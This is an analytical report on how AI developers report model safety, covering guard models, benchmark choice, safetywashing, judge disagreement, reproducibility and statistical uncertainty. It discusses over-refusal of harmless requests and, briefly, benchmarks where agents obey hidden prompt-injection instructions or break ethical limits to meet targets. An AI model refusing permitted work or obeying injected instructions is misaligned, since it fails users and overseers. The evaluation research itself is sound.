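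Anyone can download a base model from a model hub, run preference training on it for an afternoon and upload the result with "aligned" in its name. The name may be technically accurate, since "aligned" can mean only that a model has had preference training. But if another model ranked the pairs of training answers by helpfulness and writing quality, the uploaded model was trained for those qualities rather than for safety. It may refuse less often than before, because a refusal is rarely rated the more helpful of two answers.

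Users can rarely trace the earlier models and synthetic data that shaped a release, which Chae and colleagues call a "hidden heritage" problem. They propose a standard safety card on which developers would disclose both. A user could then look up how the earlier models performed, but would still need a test of the new one.

### Guard models

Some developers also release a guard model, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and flags harmful material, which the operator can then block. Guard models are easier to test than most safety measures because they sort material into categories, so a tester can count the mistakes.

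Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports test results for ShieldGemma 2, which checks images for sexual content, dangerous content and violence. Google tested it on about 500 examples for each category and compared it with three other models. In the results table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of flagged images that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmful images that the model flagged.

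| Model | Sexually explicit | Dangerous content | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 47.6 / 93.1 | 67.8 / 47.2 | 36.8 / 100.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 / 97.7 | 84.4 / 99.0 | 40.2 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.7 / 87.9 | 75.9 / 94.5 | 78.2 / 82.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 87.6 / 89.7 | 95.6 / 91.9 | 80.3 / 90.4 |

Google also combines the two figures into a single score, the F1, and ShieldGemma 2 has the highest F1 in all three categories. GPT-4o mini missed fewer harmful images than ShieldGemma 2 in every category, partly by raising many more false alarms. In the violence category, about 160 of the 500 images (32%) were violent. GPT-4o mini caught all of them but also flagged about 240 of the 340 harmless images, by calculation from Google's figures. ShieldGemma 2 missed about 15 violent images and flagged about 35 harmless ones. An operator who cannot tolerate any violent images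 might prefer GPT-4o mini, but would also lose most of the harmless ones.

The test also contained a far higher share of harmful images than most services would receive. If only 1% of a service's images were violent and ShieldGemma 2 made errors at the same rates as in the test, then out of 10,000 images it would catch about 90 of the 100 violent ones and wrongly flag about 1,030 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, compared with 80% in the test.

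These are reported scores on a test that Google designed. Google said a technical report would add results on outside datasets. Even excellent scores would be evidence about the guard, not the model it protects. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release alongside open models, since developers of honest products can use them. But they leave filters out of their list of safeguards for open weights because anyone with the model can easily switch them off.

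Guards are harder to enforce on small models that run on a user's own device. Google DeepMind advertises the smallest Gemma 4 models as able to run completely offline on phones, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents a larger one for laptops. When a model runs this way, no company's server handles the user's requests, so a guard works only if the user or the app's developer chooses to run it on the same device. A claim that a model is safe when used with a guard therefore covers only the people who keep the guard switched on.

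### Safer than what?

Developers often claim that a model is safer than another, usually its predecessor. This is easier to support than the claim that a model is safe, because the developer only has to show a difference, but it gives users less information. A model that halves its rate of harmful answers could have gone from 2% to 1% or from 60% to 30%, and a model card that reports only a "major improvement" could describe either.

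A developer can make its model look better by comparing it with a predecessor that performed badly or by omitting a competitor that does better. Comparisons also go out of date. Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 3, which Gemma 4 has since replaced, so someone choosing a model today cannot learn from Google's table whether a newer general model would do the job as well.

Refusal rates on harmful requests are incomplete without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless ones. Heron 2 refused 97% of harmful requests and Heron 1 refused 88%. Suppose the developer also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and found that Heron 2 refused 19% and Heron 1 refused 4%. If a service received 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 of these harmless ones, switching to Heron 2 would prevent 90 harmful answers and cause 3,000 more refusals of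 harmless requests. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers would be and how much people need the harmless ones.

A needless refusal can be dangerous in some settings. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents Google's newest open health model to developers building clinical tools. A doctor treating an overdose may need to ask such a tool what dose of a drug is lethal, but a general-purpose safety test might count a helpful answer as a failure. For a clinical tool, "safer" ought to mean fewer wrong or missing answers to such questions, as well as fewer answers that help someone do harm.

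A comparison between two models is informative when the developer reports both models' actual rates on the same harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI also compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with other developers' open models.

### Warnings that nobody can test

Many developers make no claim of safety and instead warn that a model "may generate harmful content". Chae and colleagues object that nobody can reproduce such a warning or act on it, since it comes without details of any test. The word "may" also makes the warning impossible to contradict, because it is equally true of a model that produces harmful content in one in a million answers and of one that does so in half of its answers.

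The warning gives users little idea of what precautions to take. Someone building a homework helper would need to know whether the model might produce violent stories, bad medical advice or insults, because each calls for a different precaution. Of the 26 ethical guidelines that Puhlfürß and colleagues analysed, 17 called on developers to explain their measures for making a model more robust or less harmful. Only one of the ten model cards in the study did so.

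Small developers can defend these warnings by pointing out that thorough safety tests are expensive. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists and carefully controlled questions, which a student uploading a fine-tuned model does not have. A plain warning at least reminds users to be careful, whereas an unsupported assurance might lead them to skip their own tests. The warning would be better if these were the only two options.

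But even a student who can't run a full safety evaluation could send the model 100 harmful requests from a public collection, read the answers and report how many were harmful. If none were, the result would rule out, with about 95% confidence, a rate above 3% for requests of that kind. The test would not cover cleverer attacks or subjects outside the collection. A developer without time for this could write "I have not tested this model for harmful answers". That would give users a definite fact and follow the advice of Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted developers to admit what they did not know.

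Cost is a much weaker defence for large companies. Alibaba had the means to test Qwen3.8 on 31 benchmarks, some with runs lasting many hours, and to explain the settings in detail, so cost probably doesn't explain why its model card reports no results from even a short test of harmful requests.

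## Which safety benchmarks developers report, and what the scores measure

Some developers report safety scores, unlike Alibaba with Qwen3.8, but they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. To judge which claims those scores support, readers need to know how the tests work and which ones the developer left out.

### From prompts to a percentage

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Testers send the model each item, such as a request for an email that would trick pensioners out of their savings, and record the answer. A judge then labels each answer. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "I can't help", or another language model with written instructions. Testers then calculate a rate, usually the share of answers labelled harmful or the share labelled safe.

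The method used to judge a model's answers can change its score. A rule that looks for an apology will count an answer as a refusal even if the model apologises and then does what was asked. A pass-or-fail rate also does not show how severe the failures were. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% used such rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. On the others, an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent could each count as one failure.

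How often users will meet harmful answers also depends on what they ask for. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests of that kind}$$

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, a gap of 13 percentage points. But in a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm. The formula therefore gives an 800-fold difference in use, with about one unrefused self-harm request and about 900 unrefused requests for sexual content per 100,000 requests of all kinds. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.

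### The main families of test

Developers can choose from at least six families of safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe many of the standard ones.

- Refusal of harmful requests. HarmBench covers 410 behaviours that break laws or social norms. Testers often add jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals.
- Needless refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often a model turns down requests it ought to answer.
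- Toxicity and bias. Toxicity tests look for hateful or abusive text. BBQ, a bias test, asks questions that the accompanying text leaves open and checks whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. Discrim-Eval checks whether a person's age, gender or race changes the model's decision on, for example, a loan or an organ transplant.
- Truthfulness. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions.
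- Dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, asks questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that bear on weapons and attacks. A model that answers more of them correctly gets a worse safety score.
- Agent behaviour. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by sending email or running programs. AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal limits to meet a performance target.

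### What release documents cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count of what developers report. It covers the documents that developers published with 186 models, 131 of which had open weights, and grades the reporting on each of seven subjects from 0 to 3. A vague statement that a model "can exhibit" a problem earned 1, a concrete result with little description of the method earned 2, and a detailed account earned 3. Grades 1 to 3 correspond roughly to a bare assertion, a reported score and a repeatable score.

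Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, was the best-covered subject, but half of the reports had nothing on it. Bias was missing from 67% of reports, unequal performance between groups from 65%, and privacy from 83%. The scoring was lenient, since a single vague sentence was enough to avoid a score of zero.

Developers differed as much as they did in the surveys of model cards. Google averaged 2.0 for both sensitive content and bias, and Meta averaged 1.75 and 1.5, though both companies' averages include some closed models. Alibaba's ten models, all with open weights, averaged 0.4 for sensitive content and 0 for bias. Alibaba averaged slightly more than Google on unequal performance (1.4 against 1.33), possibly because results in many languages count towards that category and also help to sell a model abroad.

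Reuel and colleagues also graded outside evaluations, which averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. Part of this gap arises because they scored a release report 0 on any subject it omitted, whereas they chose outside studies that had evaluated the subject.

The study did not count several of the six families. It excluded dangerous knowledge such as biosecurity and had no category for needless refusal, truthfulness or agent behaviour. A report with a zero for sensitive content might therefore include a good test of biological knowledge. Mamirov and colleagues' scores cover some of these missing topics, and the 50 models they rated lost the most points on deceptive behaviour and false statements.

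Coverage of bias has fallen over time. The figures for sensitive content are more erratic. They averaged 0.55 across 22 releases in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.36 across 11 releases in the third, the highest quarterly average since early 2023. With so few releases, a handful of thorough reports could account for the rise. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, most of them unrelated to safety tests.

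### The reasons developers give

In anonymous interviews, Reuel and colleagues asked ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models why they run and publish some evaluations and not others. One company interviewee said evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said companies play down bias because of the political climate. Another said they leave out environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

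Other reasons were more practical. Interviewees said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than most social impacts, and many of the other subjects had no good tests. Some non-profit developers lacked the staff. One interviewee said companies focus on toxicity because they already treat it as a risk to their reputation, more than they do bias. This would explain why sensitive content is the best-covered subject. A single toxic answer can embarrass a company, but it takes many answers to show bias, such as a model recommending loans less often to one group.

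Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but they are reason not to assume that developers omit scores only because they lack time or a suitable test.

### How selection can flatter a model

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose Heron 2 is as safe as Heron 1, so each has an even chance of scoring better on any test. If the developer runs eight independent tests, there is an 86% chance that Heron 2 will score better on at least three. The developer can publish three of those results and call the new model safer. Readers could discount the claim if they knew about the other five tests, but model cards rarely list the tests the developer left out.

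A developer can also drop a test between versions. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported detailed evaluations of bias and harm for OPT, the first LLaMA and Llama 2, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for the latest release they studied. Dropping a test can be reasonable if it has become "saturated", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as many models scoring so near the top that the test hardly distinguishes between them. The developer could report the old test one last time beside its replacement, so that readers can tell whether the test was saturated or the new model scored poorly on it.

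The choice of metric gives further room. R-Judge asks a model to read 571 records of agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is the F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what a model would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. It would catch every unsafe record, so its recall would be 1. Its precision would equal $p$, the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 0.527. Its score would be

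$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690$$

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so it would give the same useless model 0.5, no better than guessing.

Weak models can look safe on some tests too. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models, and the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them. If it was unable, its score gives a developer little reason to expect that a more capable successor would be safe.

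### The same models on four agent benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much the choice of benchmark matters. It catalogues 40 agent safety benchmarks and reports results for twelve models on four of them. Each figure in this selection of its results is a percentage of unsafe outcomes, so lower is better.

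| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and found a value of 0.10, no more than chance would produce.

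The table also shows how a developer could make its model look better by choosing which rivals and benchmarks to report. The developer of gpt-oss-120b could truthfully advertise that half as many AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it as against Claude Opus 4.6. The model would look worse next to Grok 4.20, and worse still on ODCV-Bench.

Some of this disagreement is expected, because a model that refuses to commit fraud may still be easy to trick with a hidden instruction. Wang and colleagues stress that tests of different behaviours can give conflicting results and all be valid. They also found that tests of similar behaviour can give consistent results. After they allowed for general knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks on a separate test of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72.

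AgentDojo and InjecAgent are harder to reconcile, because both test prompt injection. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo results reflect a real weakness, because the models ranked in much the same order across its simulated workplaces. But a fault common to all the workplaces would produce the same pattern. InjecAgent could hardly rank the models, because ten of the twelve scored 0. Whichever test is more accurate, a model card's claim that a model "resists prompt injection" means little unless the developer names the benchmark.

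The four-way comparison has other weaknesses. Llama 4 Maverick did not complete AgentHarm, and each model faced only 50 items on that test, so small differences between models are unreliable. The reversals for Grok 4.20 are far too large to be explained by the small number of items. Wang and colleagues show that small samples of models can also mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A developer who compares a release with three or four rivals has even less basis for a general claim.

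### The "safetywashing" argument

In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary progress in AI would not improve anyway. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

They took 26 chat models, from a very small Qwen 1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B, and collected their scores on twelve tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. The capability score of model $i$ was

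$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's standardised score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. They then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, with all scores arranged so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

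| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view | −0.67 |
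| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore tracked capability at least as closely as a typical ability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could cite a high MT-Bench score as evidence that a model is "aligned", even though a larger model would probably have scored higher without any safety work.

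The same paper also found that Google DeepMind, in its own documents, had reported scores on BBQ's second set of questions as a safety metric. In this set the text supplies the answer, so a model can do well by reading carefully, and scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The set was included in BBQ as a comparison for the ambiguous questions.

An improvement can be real whatever caused it. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better off, whether or not a safety team was responsible. Ren and colleagues' complaint is compatible with this, because it concerns credit and overall risk. The same growth in ability that raised TruthfulQA scores also raised dangerous knowledge, so a developer who reported only TruthfulQA would leave out the harmful part of the change.

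Later work suggests that a benchmark's correlation with capability depends on the metric and the models tested. Wang and colleagues found that on R-Judge, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless. The second correlation had been 0.85 among their first nine models. The 2024 figures also come from a particular set of models, now long superseded, and some correlations were probably stronger than they would be among close competitors because the models varied so widely in size.

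Wang and colleagues also compared 41 models from twelve developers and found that models with similar knowledge scores could differ considerably in safety, depending partly on who had made them. Developers' choices evidently affect some safety scores, so those scores are worth reporting. But two years after Ren and colleagues proposed that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, Li, Fung and colleagues were still recommending it. Li, Fung and colleagues also found that 24 of their 40 agent benchmarks measured safety without checking whether the agent remained useful, so a developer could do well on those by making the agent worse at everything.

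### Whether public benchmarks are worth reporting

None of the five safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, and four of the five developers worked in industry. Those in industry described using a changing mixture of red teaming, records of how people used the product, and user feedback. One suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

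Most of the interviewees had also stopped maintaining the tests they had published. Only one updated a benchmark regularly. He gave his datasets an expected expiry date because developers gather training data from the internet and, he argued, models soon learn from a public prompt and stop failing on it. Another had planned updates but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone used the benchmark.

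The sample was five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it cannot show what the industry does in general. The participants also described how they check products already in use, which is a different task from informing outsiders about a new model. A company that runs a chatbot can learn from recent user complaints. The developer of an open-weight model has no records from the copies people run on their own computers, so it largely cannot use this method for those copies unless it also runs a hosted version whose customers behave similarly.

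Public tests also differ from internal ones in that two developers can run the same items and anyone who downloads the weights can run them again, though gaps in method and statistical error often make this difficult. One of the five interviewees valued benchmarks for this reason, as a way to hold developers to account that the developers do not control. Li, Tang and colleagues want to keep public benchmarks alongside internal evaluations, and ask companies to publish at least a general description of the internal ones.

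Chae and colleagues give public scores a smaller role in their proposed safety card, where quantitative benchmarks are optional and the model's origins come first. The card does include a checkbox for whether developers tested safety after later training and compared the result with the base model. That is too little for a large company, which could add an established test from each family relevant to the model's uses, report the results whether or not they are flattering, and keep the same tests for the next version.

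## Whether a reported safety score can be checked and repeated

Reusing the same benchmarks across versions helps readers only if the developer also runs them the same way. Suppose an outsider downloads Heron 2, runs the developer's test and finds that the model refuses 91% of harmful requests instead of the reported 97%. If the weights are identical, the difference must come from chance or from how the two testers ran the model and labelled its answers. The outsider needs seven details to find out which.

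| Detail | What Heron 2's developer might report |
|---|---|
| Model version | The identifier of the exact files on the hub, and any filters in use |
| System prompt | The full text that the model received before each request, or "none" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, with answers limited to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Prompt set | All 400 requests, or a link to them, and how the developer chose them |
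| Judge and rubric | The judge's name and version, its instructions, and its error rates on 300 answers that people also labelled |
| Number of runs | Five answers to each request, with the harmful share taken over all 2,000 |
| Exclusions | Six empty answers, which the developer counted as refusals |

### How these details change the score

If a developer tests a model and then trains it further before release, the score belongs to a version that nobody can download. Files on a hub can also change while the model's name stays the same. The score may also depend on the system prompt, which people who run the weights themselves can leave out. If the developer's prompt told Heron 2 to "refuse anything dangerous or illegal", the 97% describes the model with that instruction.

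Sampling settings affect how much a model's answer depends on chance. A language model writes an answer by repeatedly choosing among likely next tokens, and a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a test of four small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels.

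A single answer is weak evidence of how a model handles a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer agreed with the verdict from all 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, Larsen found much better agreement, but 5% to 12% of requests still changed label between runs. Rounding differences in the computer's calculations probably caused some of these changes, and inconsistent judging also caused some. The overall refusal rate should vary less than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

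The developer also has to explain how it combined the runs. If a model answers a certain request harmfully 1% of the time, a tester who reports the share of harmful answers will record about 1%. A tester who asks 100 times and fails the model if any answer is harmful has a 63% chance of recording a failure, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The first measure is closer to what ordinary users will see, and the second is closer to what someone who keeps asking will get.

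The mix of requests can affect a safety score as much as the settings. In Larsen's test, requests about copyright drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, more than any other category. A developer who left them out would report a better safety score for the same model.

Judges can also disagree about one model's score by more than two models' scores differ. Larsen had two language models label Llama 3.1 8B's answers using the same rubric. The first counted 83.1% as refusals, and the second counted 79.3%. The second judge also counted 81.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as refusals, so Llama looks less safe than Qwen when both scores come from that judge, but safer if a reader takes Llama's score from the first.

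Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a wider spread between judges when they sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. The share of answers scored as harmful was 30% with a rule that counted every answer lacking a stock refusal phrase, 4% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 24% with a language model given a written rubric. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the answers, so they could not tell which judge was most accurate.

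### What developers leave out

Published results seldom include all the basic settings needed to repeat a test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results on benchmarks of all kinds for *Evaluation Cards*. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, most often the temperature or the limit on answer length. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. Some developers may have given their settings in documents that the collection missed, but a reader with only the score could not have repeated the test.

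Different organisations often report different scores for the same model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues could compare 181 sets of results, each for a single model, benchmark and metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%.

For one kind of safety test, there is a detailed reporting standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed it after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It applies to benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

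- Threat relevance, including the kind of misuse the test bears on, the scores that would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading, including the number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed.
- Elicitation, meaning how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, along with the model version and any safeguards in use.
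- Performance, including the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under other conditions.
- Baseline, meaning how human experts or another suitable comparison did on the same test.
- Interpretation, including the developer's conclusion, what results would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

Under STREAM, a report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, based only on information in the report itself. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a bad test thoroughly. A thorough description would still help readers see that the test was bad.

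*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these models is open-weight. All three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed available.

The study counted 23 criteria, apparently because it treated alternatives such as human and automated grading as one. For eight criteria, at least one report earned full credit on at least one test. For another eight, the best result was partial credit. No report met the remaining seven, which included these three:

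- An example question.
- A full account of elicitation.
- A statement of what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. For any single test, Anthropic fully or partially met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies could improve a good deal by copying one another's reporting. For example, on a virology benchmark that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave scores for human experts.

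On the same benchmark, the question format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which makes the benchmark, later tested both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI did not conceal the difference, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder version.

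Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold example questions because they worry that the questions could help attackers or end up in training data. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous might reveal something useful to an attacker. However, developers can black out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the trait to enhance in their sample question. Readers can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol, and can learn from a note that its difficulty is typical of the test.

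A developer who cannot publish even that much could show the full material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it, which STREAM gives credit for. Security is a much weaker reason for omitting the number of questions or runs, since disclosing these numbers would not help anyone make a weapon.

The study does not show how developers of open-weight models would score. Alibaba would score zero for Qwen3.8's model card, which has no safety results. McCaslin and colleagues consider elicitation especially important for developers who do report safety tests, because others are likely to keep improving an open model.

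Refusal tests, the most familiar evidence of safety, are outside the scope of both this version of STREAM and Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to AI evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

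### Whether the benchmark's code runs

A reader who has every setting must still get the benchmark's software working. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried this with 31 safety benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024, covering jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models. Two doctoral researchers worked on them independently, with a four-hour limit for getting the code to run, and the study kept the better result.

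The percentages in Chu and colleagues' paper imply that 12 of the 31 benchmarks ran as published, 9 ran after repairs, 3 never ran and 7 had no public code. Half of the 24 with public code therefore ran unchanged. The paper reports that 61% of the benchmark repositories needed changes before they would run, but that figure is too high because it counts every benchmark that did not run as published, including the 7 with no public code.

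Repairing a benchmark's code can change the test. Six benchmarks had problems because a later version of an OpenAI software library changed its commands. One researcher rewrote the benchmarks' commands to suit the new version, while the other added code to translate the old commands or altered the library. Both got the software running. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs produced different scores, but two teams could easily publish results under the same benchmark name after running different code.

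### How much the surrounding software can change a score

Code that runs can still produce a badly wrong score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They used each benchmark's own pipeline, meaning its prompts, settings and scoring rules, and then a standardised one. The benchmarks measure knowledge and analysis, so they bear on whether a model has dangerous abilities more than on whether it refuses. Some of the largest changes were these:

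| Model and benchmark | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | The software stopped cutting off answers at the first line break | 0% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | The limit on answer length rose from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | Scoring accepted any answer that began with the right option | 0.3% | 80.0% |
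| Gemma-4 on SecEval | The whole pipeline | 9.5% | 78.3% |
| Gemma-4 on a CTI-Bench task | The whole pipeline | 100.0% | 70.9% |

Gemma-4 received a perfect score because the software excluded answers it could not read. The model answered 1,000 questions, but the software could read only two of the answers, both of which were correct. Had it counted the other 998 as wrong, Gemma-4 would have scored 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's accuracy, which was about 71% once the software could read its answers.

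These are extreme cases. When Berriche and colleagues changed only the rule for finding the answer in a model's text, the median affected model's score changed by 1.3 points. Changes in ranking were still common, with nine of the ten models moving at least three places on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues don't present their standardised pipeline as the only correct choice.

A score that is too low is especially dangerous on a test for harmful abilities. A developer who saw Gemma-4's 9.5% might tell the public that the model knew too little about computer security to help an attacker. Naming the benchmark would not let a reader catch the mistake, because Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of the 72 pipeline settings from the benchmarks' documentation alone. The developer could catch it by reading a few dozen answers before publishing the score. The developer could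 also release the model's raw answers, with hazardous details removed, so that outsiders could rescore them without running the model.

### Whether the difference is larger than chance

Yu and colleagues found in their review that safety benchmarks typically produce a single figure with no range of uncertainty. This makes small improvements look more certain than they are.

Suppose Heron's developer sends 400 harmful requests to each model, and staff read every answer and label it correctly. Heron 1 gives 20 harmful answers and Heron 2 gives 12, so the rate falls from 5% to 3%. The developer could truthfully advertise 40% fewer harmful answers. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

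$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of requests per model. Here it gives 2.0 ± 2.7 percentage points, or from about −0.7 to 4.7. The interval includes zero, so the test has not established that Heron 2 is safer, though it may well be. With the same two rates, the developer would need about 740 requests per model before the interval excluded zero.

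The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both models answered the same 400 requests, the developer can compare their answers request by request, which may show whether the failure rate really changed. If Heron 2's 12 failures were all on requests that Heron 1 also failed, then Heron 2 fixed eight failures and introduced none, and the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 3.4 points. If the two models failed on different requests, the interval stays about as wide as before. Readers can calculate the new interval only if the developer publishes the result for each request.

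Most developers cannot afford to have people read every answer, so they use a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If the true rates are 5% and 3%, the judge will on average report

$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.03 \approx 7.4\%$$

$$0.03 \times 0.90 + 0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 5.6\%$$

Both models now look worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 2.0 points to about 1.7. More than half of the answers flagged for Heron 2 are harmless, because its harmful answers are so rare.

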